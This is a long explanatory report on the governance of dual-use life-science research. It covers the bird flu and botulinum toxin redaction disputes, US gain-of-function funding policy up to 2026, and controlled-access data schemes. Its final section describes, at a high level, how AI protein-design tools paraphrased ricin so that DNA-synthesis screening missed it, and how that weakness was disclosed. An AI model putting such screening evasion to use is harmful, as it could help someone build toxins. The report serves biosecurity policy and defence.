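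The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Later administrations have kept it. The Bush administration confirmed in November 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, that it remained in effect, and the Defense Department issued guidance supporting it in 2010. US export rules contain a matching exemption for fundamental research. But a president can withdraw the directive without asking Congress, and it does not override statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act. It also covers only research intended for publication. A university team with a federal grant that openly tests an AI model for dangerous abilities would normally be covered, while a company that tests its own model in confidence would not.

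## Does redacting a biology paper work?

Biologists have tried redacting papers rather than withholding them whole, as physicists did in 1940. In 2011 a US advisory board asked for cuts in two papers on bird flu, but the journals eventually published both in full. In 2013 another journal left out the genetic sequence of a newly discovered toxin, and more than a year passed before other scientists could show that existing medicine worked against it.

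### Journals before the bird flu papers

In February 2003, little more than a year after the anthrax letters, the editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that a paper's potential harm could sometimes outweigh its benefit to society, and that an editor should then have it changed or refuse to print it. They also recognised that journals control only part of what scientists tell each other, since researchers also communicate through seminars, meetings and online posting (National Academies, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, 2017).

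In 2005, researchers worked out the genome of the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and used it to rebuild the live virus. Shortly before the results were due to be published that October, the US government asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, to review the work. The board supported full publication and asked only for a passage on the work's safety and its value to public health, and *Science* and *Nature* published the results uncut.

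### The board asks for cuts

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it have died. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin showed that it could, at least in the laboratory. Each group modified the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. A fairly small number of mutations was enough, though the two groups found different ones. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

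The finding was a warning that nature might produce a pandemic strain. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses could look for the mutations, but an attacker could also learn from them what to build. The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn, and the government announced the board's non-binding advice on 20 December 2011. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone replicate the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

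In January, board members explained their recommendation in *Science*. They had agreed on it unanimously, knew it had no precedent in the life sciences, and compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s. They thought the release of a deadly and transmissible H5N1 virus would be a catastrophe for which the world was unprepared. According to *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* (Butler, 2012), the board also feared that full papers would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely. Meanwhile, the flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days.

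*Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to make the cuts, on the condition that the US government create a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. The government had said in December that it was working on one.

### Why nobody could build the access route

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then tried to work out how a scheme for access to the full versions would operate. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, send the material securely, and make sure that health laboratories in many countries kept it confidential. No organisation had the authority to do this, and the participants saw no way to set one up quickly under so many national laws.

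They also doubted that the cuts would protect anyone. Both groups had used well-known methods, so some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing. The participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers and preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Many were flu researchers, so they had their own interest in seeing the data. David Fidler, a specialist in security law, told Butler that the deadlock remained because the US government still disagreed.

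American export law made redaction harder. According to the National Academies, researchers who agree to limit who sees their results may lose the law's exemption for fundamental research, and may then need a licence to send the details to a colleague abroad. They generally need no licence to publish the same details openly. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, recall that the board learned after several months that redaction was not feasible. Export controls were among the reasons the journals had to publish all of the methods and results or none of them.

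### The votes of March 2012

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier and Kawaoka came to discuss their revised manuscripts, and the members also saw unpublished data on H5N1 in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning of both sides.

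| Point at issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No. The mutations do not appear to produce a virus that is both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes, directly. The modified viruses appear to spread this way and to be as pathogenic as the original strain. |
| Could someone soon misuse Kawaoka's paper? | No, for the same reason. | It is less directly useful to an attacker, because Kawaoka used less virulent strains. |
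| Would the data help public health? | They may improve the monitoring of wild viruses, the choice of vaccine strains and decisions about stockpiles. | Not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. Current monitoring cannot catch a fast-spreading strain in time. |
| What about other countries? | If the United States appears to hold back useful health information, it could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on. | Cooperation is essential, but it probably will not bring the full benefits in the near term. |
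| Is a controlled-access scheme necessary? | Yes, urgently. | Yes, urgently. |

The members had all read the same manuscript and still disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. The data could not easily settle this because, as the WHO meeting had noted, both studies were proofs of principle, not designed to measure how deadly or transmissible the viruses were. In January the board's members had described one of the viruses as keeping its high pathogenicity, so most of them had since changed their reading. If the journals had printed redacted papers in December, the public would have had the more alarming reading without the data to question it.

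The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne, and it expected other findings to emerge "in the very near future" that only selected people should see. In December the members could ask for redacted papers, but by March they could not, so we cannot tell from the votes how many would still have preferred cuts if an access scheme had existed.

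The US government accepted the recommendations on 20 April. The Netherlands carried out its own review and required an export licence for Fouchier's paper. The two papers appeared in May and June 2012.

### A toxin without its sequence

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had identified seven types, labelled A to G, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin against all of them. The California Department of Public Health then examined a sample from a baby with botulism and found a strain of bacteria that made two toxins. One was type B. The other seemed to resist every available antitoxin in tests on mice, and the department's researchers named it type H.

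In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by Stephen Arnon and his colleagues on a botulinum toxin, without the toxin's genetic sequence. CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that the researchers had proposed the omission. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database, and planned to release the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

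David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later tested a chatbot for an AI company, sat on the NSABB and had opposed full publication of the flu papers. He supported the California group in an editorial, but warned that such secrecy could only buy time and would harm science if authors used it casually. In another editorial, Relman, Casadevall and their colleagues commended the journal and said they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had been redacted for security. They asked how responsible scientists would get the data, who would count as one, and whether the restriction had an end date.

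Nobody had settled these questions. The journal's editors thought the government had checked the decision to withhold the sequence, which the government considered Arnon's to make. The editors told readers that Arnon had consulted several federal agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, writing that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding anything. Yet David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, had told Scientific American (*Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*) that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan without the agencies' opinions.

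The agencies had wanted the bacterium so that they could test it against the stockpiled antitoxin. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reconstructed the dispute from internal emails. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011, and officials from several agencies repeated the request to Arnon at a meeting in May 2012. That September, Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to persuade him and would "simply declare defeat" if the unproductive exchange continued. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

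Researchers outside government could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, a toxin specialist at Hannover Medical School, asked for it and says that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel replied that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxins for thirty years, told NPR that with the gene alone he could have made the toxin and tested it himself. The editors said that they had never meant to exclude reputable scientists and had expected the data and strains to be shared, but they had left the sharing to Arnon.

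Arnon also had trouble keeping the secret. His employer was a public body, so anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. He told the editors that his team had deleted potentially sensitive emails and kept the sequence off hard drives. He also asked them for an editorial defending the decision to withhold the sequence, in case it led to a legal dispute. Leonard Smith, an Army scientist and a friend of Arnon's, respected his caution but wished the Army had received the material two years earlier.

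### Was the toxin as dangerous as it seemed?

Some specialists doubted the claim from the start. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, objected that the strain made far more type B toxin than type H, so it was very hard to tell which had killed the mice. He suspected that type H was a hybrid of types A and F.

The CDC tested the strain soon after receiving it, and in December 2014 its scientists told NPR that the stockpiled antitoxin worked against it (Connecticut Public, *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, 2014). The part of the toxin that attacks nerve cells resembles type F, but the part that antibodies mainly bind to resembles type A, so antitoxin against type A can block it. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full results of their tests in mice and cultured nerve cells in June 2015.

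By then the sequence was public. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2014) had sequenced the strain again and deposited the genome in a public database in December 2014, when they published *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. Most of them worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Rummel was a co-author. The FDA team knew of the CDC's early results. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, said those results had made release less risky. She told CIDRAP News that the California group might have reached a different answer because it used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

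The original team kept part of its claim. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016) still called the toxin type H and reported that existing antitoxins neutralised it weakly. In the team's first experiments, antitoxin had failed at an antitoxin-to-toxin ratio of 595 to 1 and worked only at 1,190 to 1. Later research had needed ratios between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1 for experimental antitoxins, but more than 500 to 1 for the licensed product in the stockpile. The team was proposing a new three-antibody treatment, and the case for it depended partly on the weakness of existing antitoxins.

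But other researchers also found a difference. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* (2018), a review, reports that neutralisation was 20 to more than 500 times less efficient than for the reference toxins, depending on the antitoxin. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (2016) tested the toxin without type B, which removed the complication Johnson had pointed out, and found that antibodies against type A neutralised it completely. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), members of the original team accepted that antitoxin against type A works and proposed the name HA, although they thought the toxin still had implications for existing treatments. In *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (2021), Dover, Barash and colleagues finally published the California group's own full genome sequence and called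 the toxin type H again.

So the claim used to justify the secrecy, that no antitoxin existed, was wrong, though doctors might need a large dose of the existing one. Scientists could work this out only once they had the material, and until then anyone who doubted that the toxin was dangerous enough to keep secret lacked the evidence to prove it. Much of the delay came before the redaction, because Arnon's group was already refusing to share the strain in 2011. Omitting the sequence then kept scientists from using the other method of checking, the one Johnson had wanted to use, for another fourteen months.

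### Keim's verdict

Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University, had chaired the NSABB during the flu dispute and had joined Casadevall in praising the toxin redaction. He reviewed the case in a commentary published with the 2015 results, which CIDRAP News reported. He thought the researchers had recognised the danger and acted on it without being told to, and that the journal had found a good solution by warning the world while leaving out what an attacker would need. He also thought federal rules on dangerous agents had worked, because they let vetted laboratories receive the strain and test the claim without making the strain available to everyone.

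He criticised how long this took, since the other laboratories could have had the strain sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared. He wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives", though he did not say that this had happened in California. He added that heavy regulation can also slow work on treatments. He saw no need to keep the sequence from everyone, because the California group could have shared it confidentially under the kind of agreement laboratories use to exchange materials. Instead, "the genome sequence had to be re-determined" before most researchers could use it.

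Keim proposed two safeguards for future cases. A third party with no stake in the research could hold the sensitive data and decide who receives them, so that scientists would not have to ask a rival. Alternatively, a sunset clause could fix in advance when the data must become public. Hospitals and banks already protect sensitive information while letting the right people use it, he argued, so research could do the same. A neutral holder gives specialists access at once, while a sunset clause helps everyone eventually but does nothing for a health laboratory that needs the data this month. A fixed date may also arrive before a treatment does. The California group had instead tied release to the development of an antitoxin, but this set no deadline, and the condition made little sense once it turned out that an antitoxin already existed.

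The California department replied that it did not usually find agents with implications for national security, saw no immediate threat, and had chosen to proceed carefully. It had since handed control of the strain to the federal government. The reply supports Keim's case for a standing arrangement, since a department that faces such a decision once cannot be expected to design an access scheme for it. In 2025, *Science* accepted a scheme for controlled access to withheld data.

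### What a redaction can keep secret

Redaction suited the toxin better than the flu viruses. A flu specialist might reconstruct the missing methods from general knowledge, but nobody could work out the toxin's exact gene sequence that way, and only one known strain of bacteria carried it. As far as the record shows, the sequence stayed private until federal scientists chose to release it. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the H5N1 papers, so restricting them would achieve little. Colleagues, reviewers and conference audiences often know a result before an editor decides whether to publish it. Online preprints, which authors post before journal review, have made this more common since 2003.

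The cuts left an attention hazard in place, because any reader of Arnon's papers could still learn that a new form of the deadliest known poison existed and that no antitoxin worked against it. Fouchier thought the group should have waited until an antitoxin was ready and then published everything. According to NPR, one of the journal's own reviewers also suggested holding the papers, for a year or two. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the papers had little value without it. Gilberto Chavez, an official at the California department, replied that even partial information would help doctors diagnose the disease and speed up work on a treatment.

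Fouchier and Rummel had a good answer to the point about diagnosis, since laboratories could not recognise the new strain without its sequence. But publishing nothing would also have had a drawback. Johnson and Rummel could challenge the claim because they had learned of it from the papers. If Arnon had waited for a new antitoxin before publishing anything, fewer people would have asked whether the old one worked.

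Some journals decided that the approach was unworkable. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that his journal had adopted a general policy in 2012 against redacting key findings or giving them only to selected readers. He argued that reviewers cannot check findings they are not shown, and that a secret sent to a university laboratory may not stay secret. He also worried that young scientists would avoid a field in which they might not get credit for their work. *Nature* has rarely faced a difficult choice under the policy. In 2015 and 2016 it had six papers that needed a technical risk assessment, and it rejected none of them because of their risks.

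Editors are also poorly placed to judge these risks. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and former NSABB member, told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers have the training to recognise dual-use research of concern, and that funders should identify it before the work begins. In March 2012, the NSABB had similarly urged the government to deal with such risks early in the research instead of waiting for a manuscript. A federal policy issued that week applied this principle to government-funded work, and later rules went further.

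## Why did biosecurity rules move from publication to funding?

By the time a journal receives a manuscript about a modified virus, the virus already exists in a lab. The editor can ask for cuts or reject the paper, but neither makes the virus less likely to escape. A funder who reads the proposal can ask for a weaker strain or a different experiment, or refuse to pay, before anyone has spent years on the work. US officials began to act on this reasoning during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers.

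Early review is also imperfect, because scientists cannot fully predict their results. The Congressional Research Service, in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), notes that an experiment can unintentionally make a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch. Reviewers therefore have to look again while the work is under way.

### From review to prohibition

In 2004, a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink produced the academies' first report on national security and the life sciences. In *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, Kelle and Dando (2026) find that the committee's mandate put advancing biotechnology ahead of preventing its misuse. They argue that until recently American life scientists used their standing to keep controls on their field light.

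The March 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on fifteen listed pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in September 2014, gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. A month later, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposed research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, which allowed such work to resume. No other agency set up a similar review.

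Under the 2017 framework, funders still decided which of their own projects needed closer scrutiny. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the department's panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. In one NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics thought that both the pause and the 2017 framework should have covered the study, but NIH reportedly concluded that neither did. After the covid-19 pandemic, Congress and the president took up questions like this.

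A policy issued in May 2024 merged the earlier rules and covered many more pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the 2024 policy. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH said in June that it would terminate such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others.

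### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine;
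- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Separately, the policy bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern in other foreign countries.

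The seven outcomes closely match an older list from the NSABB, reproduced in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025). Under the 2012 policy, these outcomes led to a review, and only for listed agents. They now lead to a ban and apply to any agent that can cause harm. The new list also drops the older one's exception for disrupting immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification. Reviewers are still asked, in a footnote, to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but the footnote does not explain how a benefit could allow a project that meets the definition to proceed.

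Research that might produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can receive funding if reviewers are satisfied that it will stay outside the prohibited category.

| Who checks | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Judge the proposal before submitting it and attest to the answer in writing. Keep checking during the work. If it may have become prohibited research, stop at once and report this within 24 hours. |
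| Institution's review group (at least five experts without conflicts of interest) | Write a risk-benefit assessment and a safety plan with the scientist. Check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. |
| Funding agency | Look for cases that the scientist and institution missed. Decide whether to fund the work. |
| Independent review body (one for the whole government) | Recommend whether a potential case should go ahead, within 90 days where practicable. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements that found no problem. |

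The last of these bodies only partly addresses the complaint that funders were judging their own grants, because the funding agencies set it up and officials can sit on it. Reason had argued that fully independent oversight would require an act of Congress. A bill reported to the U.S. Senate (2025) that September would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. An institution may be held responsible for an employee's violation. Grant agreements must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the law on false claims, so an untrue statement about compliance could lead to a lawsuit.

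A scientist can also face penalties for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. The penalties encourage scientists to watch their work closely, but they may also make someone who notices a problem late afraid to report it. Atanda and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Snyder and colleagues that would have combined graduated enforcement with a way to report incidents without being punished.

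### What happens to publication

The policy requires little of journals. It invites them to consider special review procedures for papers that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If a journal wants authors to declare such work in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions, the status of their institution's review, and any limits on information that came with the funding.

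Those limits matter more than anything the journal does. Before receiving a grant, a scientist agrees to a safety plan, which can include warning a publisher before submission and controlling how the team shares information. The policy also lists information hazards among the harms to society that can be grounds for prohibiting research. A reviewer can therefore object to an experiment because of what an attacker might learn from the eventual paper.

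Funding rules may be hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive against restricting unclassified fundamental research, depending largely on what conditions agencies write into their grants. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research.

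### Did it take effect in November 2026?

The policy gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows 180 days. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review groups. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and review groups exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements.

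In early December it was unclear whether the agencies had met the November date, and so whether the new system was operating. A delay would not be surprising, because the executive order had called for the policy itself within 120 days and it took more than fourteen months.

### The case for the ban and the case against it

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in The Wall Street Journal. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* summarises his argument that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for such risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. The preparedness office says that a single standard replaces several complex and subjective ones.

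The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional society, replied that the banned categories are so broad that stopping work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

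Some supporters of tighter control were also unhappy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thought the policy's practical effect was so uncertain that it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believed the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

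The same article gives some evidence that the definition is too broad. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies suspended them under the earlier executive order, but the new policy largely keeps its wording. Scientists who cannot tell whether an experiment "could" cause serious harm may choose another subject rather than risk five years without grants for a wrong answer.

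### Horsepox and private money

Funding rules do little to restrain people who do not need government money. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans. Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta in Canada had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company led by Lederman, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

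The US dual-use policies did not apply because the work had no federal funding, took place abroad and used a virus that was not on the list of fifteen agents. That left the review to the journal, whose dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then the experiment was finished and the result was public. Evans had described it at a World Health Organization meeting in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017. Rejecting the paper would at most have kept the detailed methods out of one journal.

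About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that the Congressional Research Service cites. Under the 2026 policy, an institution with federal life-science funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function research among its privately funded projects and report it every year. A university with such funding would have to report a project like the horsepox one, because the policy covers recreating extinct agents, but the funding ban would not stop the project. The policy only encourages companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may count against a company that later seeks a grant or contract. According to the policy, a ban on all such research, whoever pays for it, would need further legislation.

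### Research that never enters a laboratory

Biosafety rules are mostly about containing organisms, so they fit poorly with in silico research, which scientists do entirely on computers. Someone who trains a model to predict how mutations change a virus has no samples to contain or lab accidents to report. The draft biosafety policy that NIH (2026) released for comment in August covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards.

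The argument for moving control away from publication is also weaker for computational studies. A journal can do little about a virus that already exists, but a computational study's paper, code and trained model may be the whole hazard, in which case the decision to release them matters most. Earlier control is still possible, for example by restricting the pathogen data that go into a model.

The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing such studies. Several of the workshop's planners came from publishing. Valda Vinson of the *Science* journals co-chaired the planning committee with Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* and Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press. Participants spoke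 only for themselves, and the workshop made no joint recommendations.

The 2026 policy applies its usual rules when a proposal includes creating or modifying an agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that produces software or designs new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. A test of whether an AI model can design a dangerous agent would therefore normally fall outside the ban, provided that nobody tried to build the result. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI, but the policy sets no rules for releasing designs or models.

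Rules could also apply when someone orders the DNA needed to turn a design into physical material. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Such a requirement would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

### RAND's procedure for reviewing its own findings

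Where no outside rule applies, an institution has to judge its own work. Atanda and colleagues designed a procedure for this at the Meselson Center, the part of the research organisation RAND that studies biological threats. The procedure covers only hazardous information, including findings about AI in biology, and would not be enough for a laboratory that handles organisms.

The lead researcher submits a ten-question form with the project proposal. It asks whether the work is likely to produce an information hazard, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and what benefits the world would lose if the information stayed private. A researcher who expects no hazard can stop after the first question if the center's leadership agrees. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team fills out a second, sixteen-question form, because some hazards become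 visible only once work has begun. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, to catch anything unexpected. The first form should take under half an hour and the second about an hour.

Answers to the second form feed into a five-by-five matrix. One side gives the probability of misuse, from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), on a scale adapted from US intelligence analysis. The other gives the impact, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each of the 25 cells belongs to one of four risk groups, and each group has a recommended action:

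- **Low:** proceed without restriction.
- **Intermediate:** do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data.
- **High:** do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical:** do not do the research.

In the paper's example, a study that scores 3 for probability and 2 for impact falls into the intermediate group, so the center would publish the results without the methods. Leaders are meant to treat the matrix as one consideration, along with the team's written answers about risks and benefits.

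Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes. Probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can get the same score, even though the expected harm is a hundred times greater at 1 per cent. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. The scores are also guesses by people who may know little about attackers, and who can answer "I don't know" to some questions about preventing and detecting misuse. The team tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, which can show that the form is usable but not that its results are correct.

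The procedure also relies heavily on self-regulation. Leaders can ask a group of experts to review difficult cases, but every decision stays inside the center, which has its own interest in publishing. Sharing results only with selected people may not keep them secret. One expert the team consulted warned that once the government has information, even on a need-to-know basis, its spread is very difficult to control.

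## How can sensitive data be shared with vetted researchers only?

Human geneticists have for years restricted data to selected people to protect the privacy of volunteers, and conservationists have done the same to protect rare animals and plants from collectors. Both groups had to work out who should get the details, which nobody managed to do for the bird flu papers in 2012. Biologists are now adapting these methods to data and software that could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen.

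### Genetic records

NIH runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which stores genetic and health data from participants in medical studies. Anyone can read descriptions of the studies. A researcher who wants individual records files a request that names the data, the planned use and any collaborators, and the researcher's institution co-signs it. A committee of NIH employees then checks whether the plan fits what the participants consented to. According to FaceBase, a repository for research on how the face develops, the person who files such a request must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, and must answer for everyone else who will use the data. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians cannot apply themselves.

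Until 2008, dbGaP also let anyone download aggregate results, such as how common each genetic variant was among a study's patients, because an average over a thousand people seemed anonymous. That August, Nils Homer and colleagues published a method in *PLoS Genetics* for telling whether a particular person's DNA was part of such a group. Whoever uses the method compares that person's DNA profile, variant by variant, with the averages for the group and the general population. One person barely shifts the average for any single variant, but the shifts add up over many thousands of variants. Someone with a neighbour's DNA could therefore learn that the neighbour had joined a study of patients with a particular disease. NIH began requiring approval from its access committees to see the aggregate data, and made most of the data public again only in 2018.

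The committees can take months to decide, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem designed to block unpopular lines of research, and rejected applicants have little or no chance to appeal. Universities also have to pay for secure storage. NIH's *2026 Extramural Community Days* (2026) included sessions on meeting a federal computer security standard and verifying users' identities.

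The restrictions may soon cover more kinds of data. Between December 2025 and March 2026, NIH (2026) collected public comments on a draft policy for controlled-access data. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft lists precise locations, biometric identifiers and facial images among the data that need protection.

### Where rare species live

Conservationists can often avoid vetting anyone by publishing a blurred version of the data. Arthur Chapman's 2020 guide for the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international network that shares species records, ties the amount of blurring to the risk. It advises data holders to withhold the locations of the most sensitive species altogether, and to round the coordinates of others to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of a degree (roughly 11 kilometres, 1 kilometre or 100 metres). A map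 accurate to 11 kilometres still shows which region a plant grows in, but it won't lead a collector to it.

Publishing exact locations has harmed species by leading collectors to them. In a 2006 letter to *Science*, Bryan Stuart and three colleagues reported that after scientists named *Goniurosaurus luii*, a cave gecko from southern China, in 1999, prices reached $1,500 to $2,000 an animal and the gecko disappeared from the place where scientists had first found it. When Jian-Huan Yang and Bosco Chan described two related geckos in 2015, they left the locations out of the paper, gave them to government agencies, and offered them to other scientists on request. Collectors still learned that the two geckos existed, but they had to find them on their own.

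Blurring does not work for all sensitive data. A rounded coordinate still shows roughly where an animal lives, but a toxin's genetic sequence with some letters missing is of little use to the scientists who need it. Holders of such data can either keep all of it private or check who receives it.

### The flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. Their software mostly compares orders with known natural sequences. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software no longer matched it to a known sequence, but the protein might still work. They called this paraphrasing, and the work became the Paraphrase Project.

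They began with ricin, a well-known poison, and generated thousands of altered versions on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening systems, which did not flag them. Horvitz then told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. The team chose coordinated disclosure, a practice borrowed from software security.

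Early on, the researchers had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, compared this to not putting up a door behind people who are already in the room.

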